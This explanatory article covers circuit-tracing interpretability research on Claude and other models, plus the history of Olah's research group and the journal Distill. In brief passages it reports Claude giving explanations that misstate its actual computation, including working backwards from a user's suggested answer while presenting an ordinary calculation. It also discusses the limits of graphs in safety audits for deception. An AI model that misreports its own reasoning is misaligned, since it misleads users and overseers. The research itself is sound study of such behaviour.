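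The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers estimate how much each node matters. They ignore the signs of the connections, rescale those into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply along each path. If a Dallas feature supplies 60% of a Texas feature's input, and the Texas feature supplies 50% of the output's, this path gives the Dallas feature an influence of 0.3. Adding up paths of every length gives

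B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the table of rescaled connections and I is the identity matrix. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

They then manually label the remaining features and group those with similar roles. For example, when the 18-layer research model completes an acronym, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group, since only the initial D matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for every case. The diagrams in the two papers therefore depend on human judgement for both the labels and the groups.

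### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first work out the state and then the capital. The graph contains these steps:

1. The token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features related to Texas.
2. The token "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features for naming a capital.
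3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both excite features for saying "Austin", which raise the logit of that word.

There are also direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing activations in Claude itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

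In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that a representation of the state contributes to the answer. If the California features had only changed the subject to California, "Los Angeles" would have been at least as natural an answer as the capital. The model still named a capital, so the rest of the circuit evidently worked on the new state. Similar swaps succeeded with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activations.

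But the agreement between graph and experiment is partly automatic. The researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. The effects after that layer, especially on the final answer, are the informative results. The researchers usually chose the layer where the effect was largest, and often had to push features well below zero or far above their normal activations. They suspect such large changes were needed because the graph captures only part of each mechanism.

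Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B without using a learned dictionary. Small sets of ordinary MLP neurons carried out steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of transcoders, although the experiment provides no direct evidence about Claude.

It also raises the question of whether transcoders are necessary. Earlier comparisons used an MLP's output, which mixes its neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Raw neurons also leave no error term and need no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero and compared the neurons with their features, which did better on all their measures. They still think neurons can give useful graphs.

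### Rhymes, sums and an invented name

In one rhyming couplet, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. These features also influenced the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The team had expected Claude to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

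When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated features for "green" there, it wrote one ending in "green", but the same change at other tokens had no effect. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the lines ended in the injected word 70% of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", so the count may not be limited to exact matches. The experiment shows that Claude can write towards a word represented in advance, but it is weaker evidence of how often Claude does so without intervention. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

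Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the problem 36 + 59. One set of features estimates the size of the sum, another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. One important feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, much like an entry in a memorized addition table.

A short calculation shows why the model needs such intermediate features. Suppose one feature simply adds an input p(x) from the first number to an input q(y) from the second. Then

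[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If a feature's input is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to some wrong sums.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. Claude answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave a less neat result, 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, but the graph contained no such procedure.

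The same addition feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Other case studies also found features shared across languages. For prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. To get this result, they had to set the features to about six times their normal activation.

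A study of invented answers found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when Claude acts as an assistant, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers made up the name Michael Batkin, and Claude declines to answer when asked which sport he plays. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that activating the features for known answers made Claude say quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

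### What changed since the vision circuits

Olah's group had explained curve detectors in InceptionV1 by reading the weights between neurons. The 2025 method still explains behaviour by features and the linear connections between them, but these are different from the neurons and weights studied in InceptionV1.

| | Vision circuits, 2020 | Attribution graphs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The network's own neurons | Features of a trained substitute |
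| Connections | Weights stored in the network | Activation times weight |
| Inputs covered | Any image | One prompt |
| Movement between positions | Fixed grids of weights | Copied attention weights, left unexplained |

A graph for 36 + 59 can't directly explain how Claude adds other numbers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs fall short of the goal of circuits research, which is to find units and connections that are valid on every input. They also tried to calculate such general connections, using the virtual weights introduced in 2021, but between single features instead of whole layers.

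This often gave large connections between features that are never active together. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, many directions overlap by accident, and the resulting weights, called interference weights, may never affect anything the model does. The researchers therefore rescaled each connection V by how often the two features occur together:

rescaled connection = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

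where E is an average over many texts. Far more of the strongest connections then made sense. But this correction can hide inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off will never be active alongside it.

Limiting the analysis to one subject also helped. In the small research model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition, and most of the general connections in this setting were understandable. Anthropic still used the rescaled connections in May 2026 to distinguish the two similar features for "green". When the question was about green's code, suppressing the feature tied to numerical colour codes changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

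### How much do the graphs capture?

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures, which concern different models and shouldn't be combined into one score.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token with all MLPs replaced | 18 layers | 50% |
| Error in predicting MLP outputs | 18 layers | 11.5% |
| Error in predicting MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |

The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult set of tokens, which the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. It would presumably be higher on ordinary text. The test is also severe because an error anywhere in the network can change the final token, a problem the graphs avoid by including error terms.

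The error terms also limit what a graph can explain, because they influence features but have no explanation themselves. In a graph for one representative prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens through features, and the rest began at error terms. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led Claude to refuse.

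To test whether the graphs predict cause and effect, the researchers removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, which is reasonably good but covers only effects soon after the change. When they disturbed the substitute model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but much less after further layers. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones by this measure, even though they predicted MLP outputs better.

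A graph can also use the wrong level of detail. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Feature labels are unreliable too. The team thought, from text examples alone, that the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every combination of two-digit numbers. Such mistakes are probably more common with features for subjects like refusal or deception, where nobody can list all the cases.

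Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, and even in these cases the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does. An experienced researcher can often spot an important mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic's summary gives an estimate of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At that rate, nobody could check by hand the thousands of words a model may write while reasoning.

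Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing suspicious in a graph during a safety audit is only very modest evidence that the model is safe, which seems right given these numbers. A graph that reveals a hidden step can still be useful, because researchers can then test that step directly. In one case study, the graph showed Claude working backwards from a user's suggested answer to a hard maths problem, while its written explanation looked like an ordinary calculation.

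### Missing attention circuits

Because the method copies attention weights from the original model, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the theory of induction heads had explained in 2021. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed Claude copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

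Attention is harder to divide among features because each score depends on two tokens at once. If dₛ and dₜ are the directions of features at the two tokens, the part of the score that comes from features is

score = Σₛ Σₜ aₛ aₜ (dₛᵀ W_QK dₜ)

With about 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs to consider for each attention head and each pair of tokens. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads.

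Anthropic published an update on attention in April 2025 and, in July, Kamath and colleagues' method for adding these pairs to attribution graphs. Critics at OpenAI agreed this was progress but objected that the explanations usually still involve many heads at once. By 2026 Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, also offered a tool from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team that uses an interpretable substitute for attention to produce graphs.

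### Open tools and outside tests

In May 2025, two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, released a free code library for making attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes how Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia so people could make graphs for two small open models in a web browser. By August, users had made over 7,000 graphs. Training a new transcoder is a larger job. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

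The interpretability company Goodfire built its own version of circuit tracing and tested it on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and co-authors had already found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder had about 590,000 features and reached a token accuracy of 59%.

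Many of the features in Goodfire's graph were relevant, but they didn't reproduce the known neurons. One strong feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire had selected the features from a graph for a single starting year, 1711, and there may be similar features for other ranges. Even so, the graph broke a fairly general comparison into narrower pieces. This test is more informative than another attractive example because the graph could be compared with an independent account of the mechanism.

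Five organizations, including Anthropic, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reviewed the subject together in August 2025. In the introduction, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many questions about models. Hanna and two colleagues report in the review that groups using other models had reproduced many of the original findings. They also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the graphs show separate lookup-table entries for combinations of digits. Both descriptions may predict the answer to 36 + 59, but a single graph doesn't show the helix that connects all the sums.

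The review also describes an experiment showing that a substitute can imitate the original model more closely without giving more complete graphs. The researchers trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to make its outputs more like the original model's. The KL divergence between their output distributions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that the graphs could trace back to the input also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

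### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI tried to avoid substitutes by training models with very few connections from the start. Ordinary training produces a dense web of connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

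They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They fixed everything outside this part at its average activation and aimed for a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance on code. Removing just the circuit made the model much worse at the task. Anthropic had not tested whether the simplified diagrams in its papers could produce the answer by themselves, so OpenAI's circuits passed a stricter test, though on much easier tasks.

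One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The explanation also includes a later attention head, which uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which selects the matching mark.

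Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that the model should close long nested lists with too few brackets, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction by making the lists longer, and the model did start making the mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

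Each of the three circuits they explained in detail still took about a day of a researcher's work, and they had picked these three for their apparent simplicity. The quotation circuit uses 9 of its main components' 41 connections. The bracket circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were understandable on their own, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

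The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the strongest models. As a possible way around this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the two models share some usable information about the task, but the dense model could still process that information through a different circuit.

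## Which people moved from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic, and who did not?

Only two people who worked on this research at Google continued it at Anthropic. Chris Olah went there via OpenAI, and Shan Carter rejoined him after a gap. The other main contributors worked at one or two of the three companies.

| Person | At Google | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | DeepDream, feature visualization, attribution | Led the Clarity team | Co-founder, interpretability research lead |
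| Alexander Mordvintsev | DeepDream, the original code, the first interfaces | – | – |
| Ludwig Schubert | Lucid code library, pictures of every channel | High-low frequency detectors | – |
| Shan Carter | Design, activation atlases | Tools for studying circuits | Co-author by 2023 |
| Arvind Satyanarayan | Interfaces for explaining decisions | – | – |
| Nick Cammarata | – | Curve detectors, larger circuits | – |
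| Gabriel Goh | – | First circuit motif, CLIP neurons | – |
| Michael Petrov | – | Tools for studying circuits | – |
| Nelson Elhage | – | – | Transformer circuits, superposition |
| Catherine Olsson | – | – | Induction heads |
| Neel Nanda | – | – | Transformer circuits, before moving to Google DeepMind |

### Olah's route to Google

Olah has no university degree. In a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he describes leaving university to support an acquaintance from a Toronto hacker space whom the police wrongly suspected of making bombs. A court acquitted the man. In 2012 Olah won a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which funds people under 20 to pursue their own projects. He spent about a year working on 3D printers before switching to machine learning.

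Michael Nielsen played a large part in the switch. He was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series in Toronto to prepare for it. He then treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, accepted Olah as a PhD student, but Olah didn't take the place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, which then had about 30 people. The internship lasted two years.

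Olah thinks he was valuable early on because he had an unusual combination of skills in illustration and machine learning. For a while he may have been the best in the world at doing both together, though he was not exceptional at either. This fits his work at Google, where he drafted most of *Feature Visualization* and made the first versions of most of its interactive diagrams.

Accounts of how long Olah stayed at Google differ. The interviewer says four years in the introduction and later suggests six, and Olah replies that it was five or so, maybe six. IQ.wiki's encyclopedia entry *Chris Olah* dates his time there from 2014 to 2018, while Quiroz-Gutierrez has him starting in 2015. Three or four years seems most likely, because he took up machine learning only around 2013, worked with Nielsen before the internship, and was at OpenAI by March 2019. That leaves too little time for six years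 at Google and barely enough for five.

### Why he moved

Olah told 80,000 Hours that after a few years at Google he had a much clearer idea of how to do interpretability research, and that his approach was idiosyncratic. He wanted to build a group around it, share the work publicly while it was in progress, and involve outsiders. He discussed this with his manager and Dean, who were supportive, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He didn't explain why. He founded the Clarity team at OpenAI.

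Olah gave more detailed reasons for helping to start Anthropic in his other 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that companies would keep building larger models whatever he did, and that large models have safety problems that small ones lack. For example, some large models gave false answers to questions although they could demonstrably produce the right ones. Smaller models had too much trouble producing coherent text for this problem to show up.

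He estimated that safety researchers who rely on other people's models work one to three years behind the newest models. Even researchers inside a company that trains large models might be six months to a year behind if they aren't closely involved in the training. He therefore wanted an organization where one team trained large models and studied their safety.

He added two secondary arguments. The first was that if large models were inherently dangerous, only research on them could produce evidence strong enough to build support for a dramatic slowdown. The second was that if AI could be made safe, it might greatly reduce problems such as global poverty and factory farming, so failing to develop it well would also be a serious loss.

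These arguments explain why Olah wanted to work where people train large models, but not why he left OpenAI, which was already training them. He even said that the research he did at OpenAI on CLIP's neurons would have been impossible without access to the newest models. He came closest to comparing the labs when he gave an example in which one lab devotes 5% of its effort to safety and Anthropic 50% or 70%. He didn't name the other lab, and he doubted that such percentages were the right way to think about it. He did say that Anthropic's big bet on interpretability was unusual, which is a more personal reason for someone in his field to join.

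### The people who stayed at Google

Mordvintsev made the discovery that started this line of research. According to Olah, Mordvintsev found the earliest DeepDream results and gave a talk about them, which excited Olah so much that he dropped all his other projects to join in. Olah later felt that the group had attracted enormous attention without really understanding what it had found. He compared DeepDream to distorted glass that happens to enlarge things, and feature visualization to the lens that people later learned to make.

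Mordvintsev also did much of the work behind *Feature Visualization*, and all its experiments build on code he wrote. In 2015 he introduced jitter, a small random shift of the image before each optimization step, and two of the six steps in the 2017 recipe are shifts of this kind. He was the first of the group to even out the frequencies in the gradient, which led to the article's main technical contribution, and the first to use a diversity term. Olah refined both ideas.

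*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also grew out of the interfaces Mordvintsev had built in 2015. Its contribution statement attributes many of its ideas to him.

In July 2018 Mordvintsev was the first author of another *Distill* article, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, with Schubert and Olah among his co-authors. Carter and co-authors thanked him for feedback on their 2019 article about activation atlases. A year later, Olah and colleagues wrote that all their work on InceptionV1 was indebted to him. He stayed at Google, where he began working on simulated cells that learn to grow into patterns. Mike Tyka, the third author of the DeepDream post, published a way of smoothing optimized images with bilateral filters in 2016, but did not co-author the later articles.

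Most of the group's interface designers did not move either. Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces for the 2018 article and wrote its text with Olah. Katherine Ye built early prototypes for showing which parts of an image mattered. Ian Johnson built a diagram of how groups of neurons connect across layers, and later inspired activation atlases. Zan Armstrong helped with the atlases' interactive diagrams. In his June 2020 talk, Olah listed all four, along with Mordvintsev, as friends at other organizations.

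### Schubert and Carter

Schubert followed Olah from Google to OpenAI. For the 2017 article, he made several diagrams and the appendix, which has pictures of every channel in InceptionV1. He was also one of the three main developers of Lucid, the group's code library, and wrote the programs that generated the 2018 article's diagrams on many machines at once. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which appeared after his move, he measured how often the hand-made patches fooled the network. At OpenAI he also did his own research, including the detailed analysis of high-low frequency detectors. He did not co-author Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers on transformers.

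Carter began as an adviser on design. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges his feedback, and a few months later he co-authored the next article, contributing design ideas and polish. By 2019, while still at Google, he was leading a project. He wrote most of the atlas article and ran most of its experiments.

He can't have been at OpenAI for much more than a year. *Zoom In* lists him there on 10 March 2020, but Olah's slides from that June leave him out of the Clarity team and put him first among the friends elsewhere. He probably left in the spring of 2020, but he may have left slightly earlier, because authors often list the employer for whom they did the work.

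Carter didn't move from OpenAI to Anthropic with Olah when the company began, though author lists alone would give the wrong impression. He co-wrote the March 2021 article on CLIP's neurons, but Olah had said nine months before it was published that he was at another organization. By October 2023 he had rejoined Olah's group, bringing experience from both Google and OpenAI. At Anthropic he co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* that month and *Circuit Tracing* in 2025.

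### The newcomers at OpenAI

In June 2020 the Clarity team consisted of Olah, Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Petrov. Cammarata, Goh and Petrov had not co-written the Google articles, and they did much of the research that distinguishes the OpenAI years from the earlier work.

Olah built the tools for the first attempts to explain neurons by their weights. Goh then took up this work and discovered the first motif, the group's later term for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. In this motif, a network uses negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. Goh also did unpublished work on studying the differences between two networks, so that researchers would not have to start again with every new model.

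Cammarata then took over and greatly increased the number of neurons the group could explain by their weights. He also brought in the comparison with systems biology, from which the word "motif" comes, after two acquaintances introduced him to it. Petrov built software infrastructure for the research with Carter, Schubert and Cammarata. Examining thousands of neurons would hardly have been possible without it.

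Goh, Petrov and Cammarata did not co-author Anthropic's early papers. Goh stayed at OpenAI, led the research on CLIP, and helped train the large sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 in 2024. Petrov also stayed for some time and contributed to GPT-4. Cammarata, who did the original research at OpenAI, is now at Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

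### Early contact with Anthropic's founders

The acknowledgements in the Google and OpenAI articles name many people who later worked at Anthropic, including five of Olah's future co-founders. In 2017 Olah and his co-authors thanked Dario Amodei for comments and support. In 2018 they thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, and three of them, Amodei, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, later worked at Anthropic. They also thanked Jack Clark for helping the article reach a wider audience. *Zoom In* adds Daniela Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Amanda Askell and Evan Hubinger.

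An acknowledgment proves very little, because people thank others for anything from months of advice to a single comment on a draft, and by 2020 several of these people worked at the same company as Olah. The final list of colleagues and friends in *Zoom In* has 40 names, including Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, who did not leave with Anthropic's founders, and Christian Szegedy, who designed InceptionV1 at Google. The list includes some future Anthropic staff, but also groups of people who later went elsewhere. *Zoom In* also thanks Tom McGrath, who later co-founded Goodfire, for pointing out a parallel with the philosophy of science.

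Olah told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei were already friends in 2012 or 2013, long before Anthropic, when Amodei was a graduate student. At a dinner with Amodei in that period, Olah pitched his 3D-printing software to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 Olah and Amodei were co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of research problems. Their friendship predates DeepDream, so Olah's link to Anthropic's leadership did not depend on his interpretability research, though a shared interest in safety probably helped.

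Martin Wattenberg, a visualization researcher, appears in the acknowledgements of the 2017, 2018 and 2020 articles. In 2022 he co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition* while working at Harvard rather than Anthropic.

### The new group at Anthropic

*Zoom In* had six authors, and only Olah is also listed on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published 21 months later. The first three names on the new paper are Elhage, Nanda and Olsson, and Olah's is last. More of the team changed than in the move from Google to OpenAI, when at least Schubert and, for a time, Carter came along.

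Olah and the new group did the transformer work together. Olah found the induction heads, and Olsson and Elhage led the later study of how these heads develop. Olsson is the clearest example of someone moving from the acknowledgements to a main contributor role.

Other co-authors brought experience that the Clarity team had not needed when it studied a finished image classifier. Brown had led the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and McCandlish had studied how language models' performance improves with size. Olah told 80,000 Hours that very large models are so unwieldy that much ordinary research software stops working, and that safety researchers need special engineering and help from people who have trained such models. The long author lists on Anthropic's papers therefore include people who made the models available as well as those who analysed them.

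The group kept changing. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton led the main papers on sparse autoencoders, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey led the main 2025 papers on tracing circuits. None of the four had co-written the Google or OpenAI articles. Some newcomers already had their own results. Hoagy Cunningham's group published a paper on sparse autoencoders shortly before Anthropic published its own. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and worked on *Circuit Tracing*.

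Nanda left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, where he led the interpretability team. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of problems more directly relevant to safety. Callum McDougall, one of the paper's eight authors, had also co-written Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*. Google thus has a group with ties to Olah's research again, but through people who worked at Anthropic rather than those who stayed at Google in 2018.

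### How much depends on Olah?

If continuity means the same people working together, Olah provided almost all of it, especially in 2021, when no other member of the Clarity team was writing papers at Anthropic. He could also set the direction of the work, because he founded the team at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which employed the next team.

But Olah was seldom the only source of the ideas. Mordvintsev supplied the first methods, Goh and Cammarata worked out most of the detailed circuits, and Elhage, Olsson and others helped extend the approach to transformers. In his June 2020 slides, Olah credited "all the good stuff" to his collaborators. The contribution statements support much of this, though it may be partly politeness. They probably don't understate his role, since he wrote most of the text of several of these articles. When an interviewer suggested that he had virtually founded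 the field, Olah replied that many people had created different branches of it and that he had pursued one particular vision.

OpenAI continued the research after Olah left, training sparse autoencoders and then models with very few connections. Cunningham's group, which was outside the three companies, arrived at sparse autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic. The methods would therefore probably exist without Olah, although it is less likely that a single group would have gone from DeepDream to circuits inside a commercial language model.

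Olah's influence is easier to see in the choice of method. Anthropic's group, including Olah, concluded that neurons were too mixed up to study directly and trained second networks to separate the features. In 2026 Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. He writes that the famous examples of mixed neurons had convinced him too, but he now thinks researchers misread them and that the network's own neurons and circuits are the right things to study. His essay is informal, and he calls its thesis a working hypothesis. Olah and Cammarata, both central members of the 2020 team, have been associated with opposite approaches to the same problem. If Cammarata had led the work at Anthropic instead of Olah, the group might have spent the following years studying neurons directly.

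## Which research and publishing habits carried over?

Anthropic's interpretability papers are still long web pages with interactive diagrams and a careful record of who did what, like the articles Olah's group wrote at Google and OpenAI. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, marks the lead and core contributors among its 27 authors with symbols. These habits come from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that opened in March 2017 with Olah and Carter among its editors.

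### *Distill* and research debt

The journal grew out of a complaint about how scientists explain their work. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. They argue that much of the climb, which people take for granted, is unnecessary and comes from poor explanations and half-digested ideas. They call the work of making an idea understandable "interpretive labour". Research debt builds up when nobody does this work.

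If N researchers want to follow each other's work, each writes one explanation and reads N − 1, so the effort per person grows roughly as a + bN, where a is the time it takes to explain an idea and b the time it takes to understand a colleague's. To use invented numbers, if 100 researchers each spend 10 hours writing up an idea badly, and each write-up takes 5 hours to understand, each person spends 10 + 99 × 5 = 505 hours. If they instead spend 30 hours writing, and each write-up then takes only 2 hours to understand, the total per person falls to 30 + 99 × 2 = 228 hours. When there is too much to read, people specialize and the field fragments.

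Olah and Carter thought many researchers would happily do this work but couldn't make a career of it because institutions didn't count it as research. *Distill* was meant to fix that by publishing explanations and interactive articles as proper scientific papers. According to Kiwix's copy of the Wikipedia article *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set up the journal. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, called the launch overhyped and pointed out that most of its authors worked at Google.

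*Distill* (2018) reported that in its first year or so it had published only 12 papers but had over a million readers. The editors kept every article in a public GitHub repository and conducted the reviews there, so readers could follow the discussion between authors and reviewers and send in corrections after publication. Several articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, programs that run in a web browser, so readers could repeat or change an experiment within minutes. About 6,000 people had opened one, roughly 3% of the readers of those articles. That is probably far more people than usually rerun the code behind a machine learning paper.

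### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, *Distill* announced a year's break that might become indefinite, and it never resumed publication. The four people who drafted the statement, including Olah and Cammarata, wrote frankly about burnout.

Distill's editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs. In 2018 they estimated that mentoring one article's authors could take 20 to 80 hours, and they had spent more than 50 hours redesigning diagrams and improving the text for some early articles. They then had to decide whether to accept the article they had just helped write. Making the editor a co-author would have rewarded the work but created a conflict of interest, and critics already complained that too many articles had editors as authors. To avoid looking corrupt, the journal held back several articles by its own editors that it considered valuable.

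They had also stopped believing in the original plan, because open-minded institutions took a good web article seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. The amount of work held people back, as did the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required.

The editors also had doubts about peer review. Most papers interest only a handful of researchers, the same people a journal asks to review them, and it is unclear how many errors reviewers catch. The editors preferred that authors ask colleagues for comments and then publish the work themselves, which they found was usually faster and produced more useful advice. That is plausible, but authors who choose their own reviewers are less likely to hear from someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong. The editors conceded that journal review can push groups at different institutions to engage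 with each other's criticism. They also warned that an article on one organization's blog may look like that organization's property, which could discourage outside collaborators.

### From a journal to a company's website

Less than six months later, Anthropic published its first transformer papers on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The name comes from an experiment at *Distill*, whose editors had worried in 2018 that their high standards made authors hold back early results. In 2020 they tried a looser format for research on circuits, the thread, which *Distill* described as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. It combined short exploratory articles with comments from experts in neighbouring fields and an open Slack chat channel where anyone could suggest an article or ask for a small project. The Circuits thread had nine articles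 by April 2021.

| | Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A volunteer-run journal | Anthropic |
| Who decides what appears | The thread's earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagree | Anthropic |
| Outside comment | Open channel, expert commentary | Comments that accompany some papers |
| Early results | Short articles | Notes and *Circuits Updates* |
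| Main subject | InceptionV1, which anyone can download | Claude, whose weights are private |

Anthropic acknowledges on the site that its work on transformers builds heavily on the *Distill* thread. The first batch, in December 2021, included exercises and some very rough video talks alongside the main paper. Since May 2023 the team has also published *Circuits Updates*, which collect small results. Some are early results from work it expects to publish more on within months, and others are too minor for a paper. There were eight updates in 2024 and seven in 2025, although people sometimes call them monthly. Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The updates are a sensible answer to the problem of 2018, because small findings and failed ideas now reach other researchers within weeks. But readers may forget the warning and cite a tentative finding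 as an established result.

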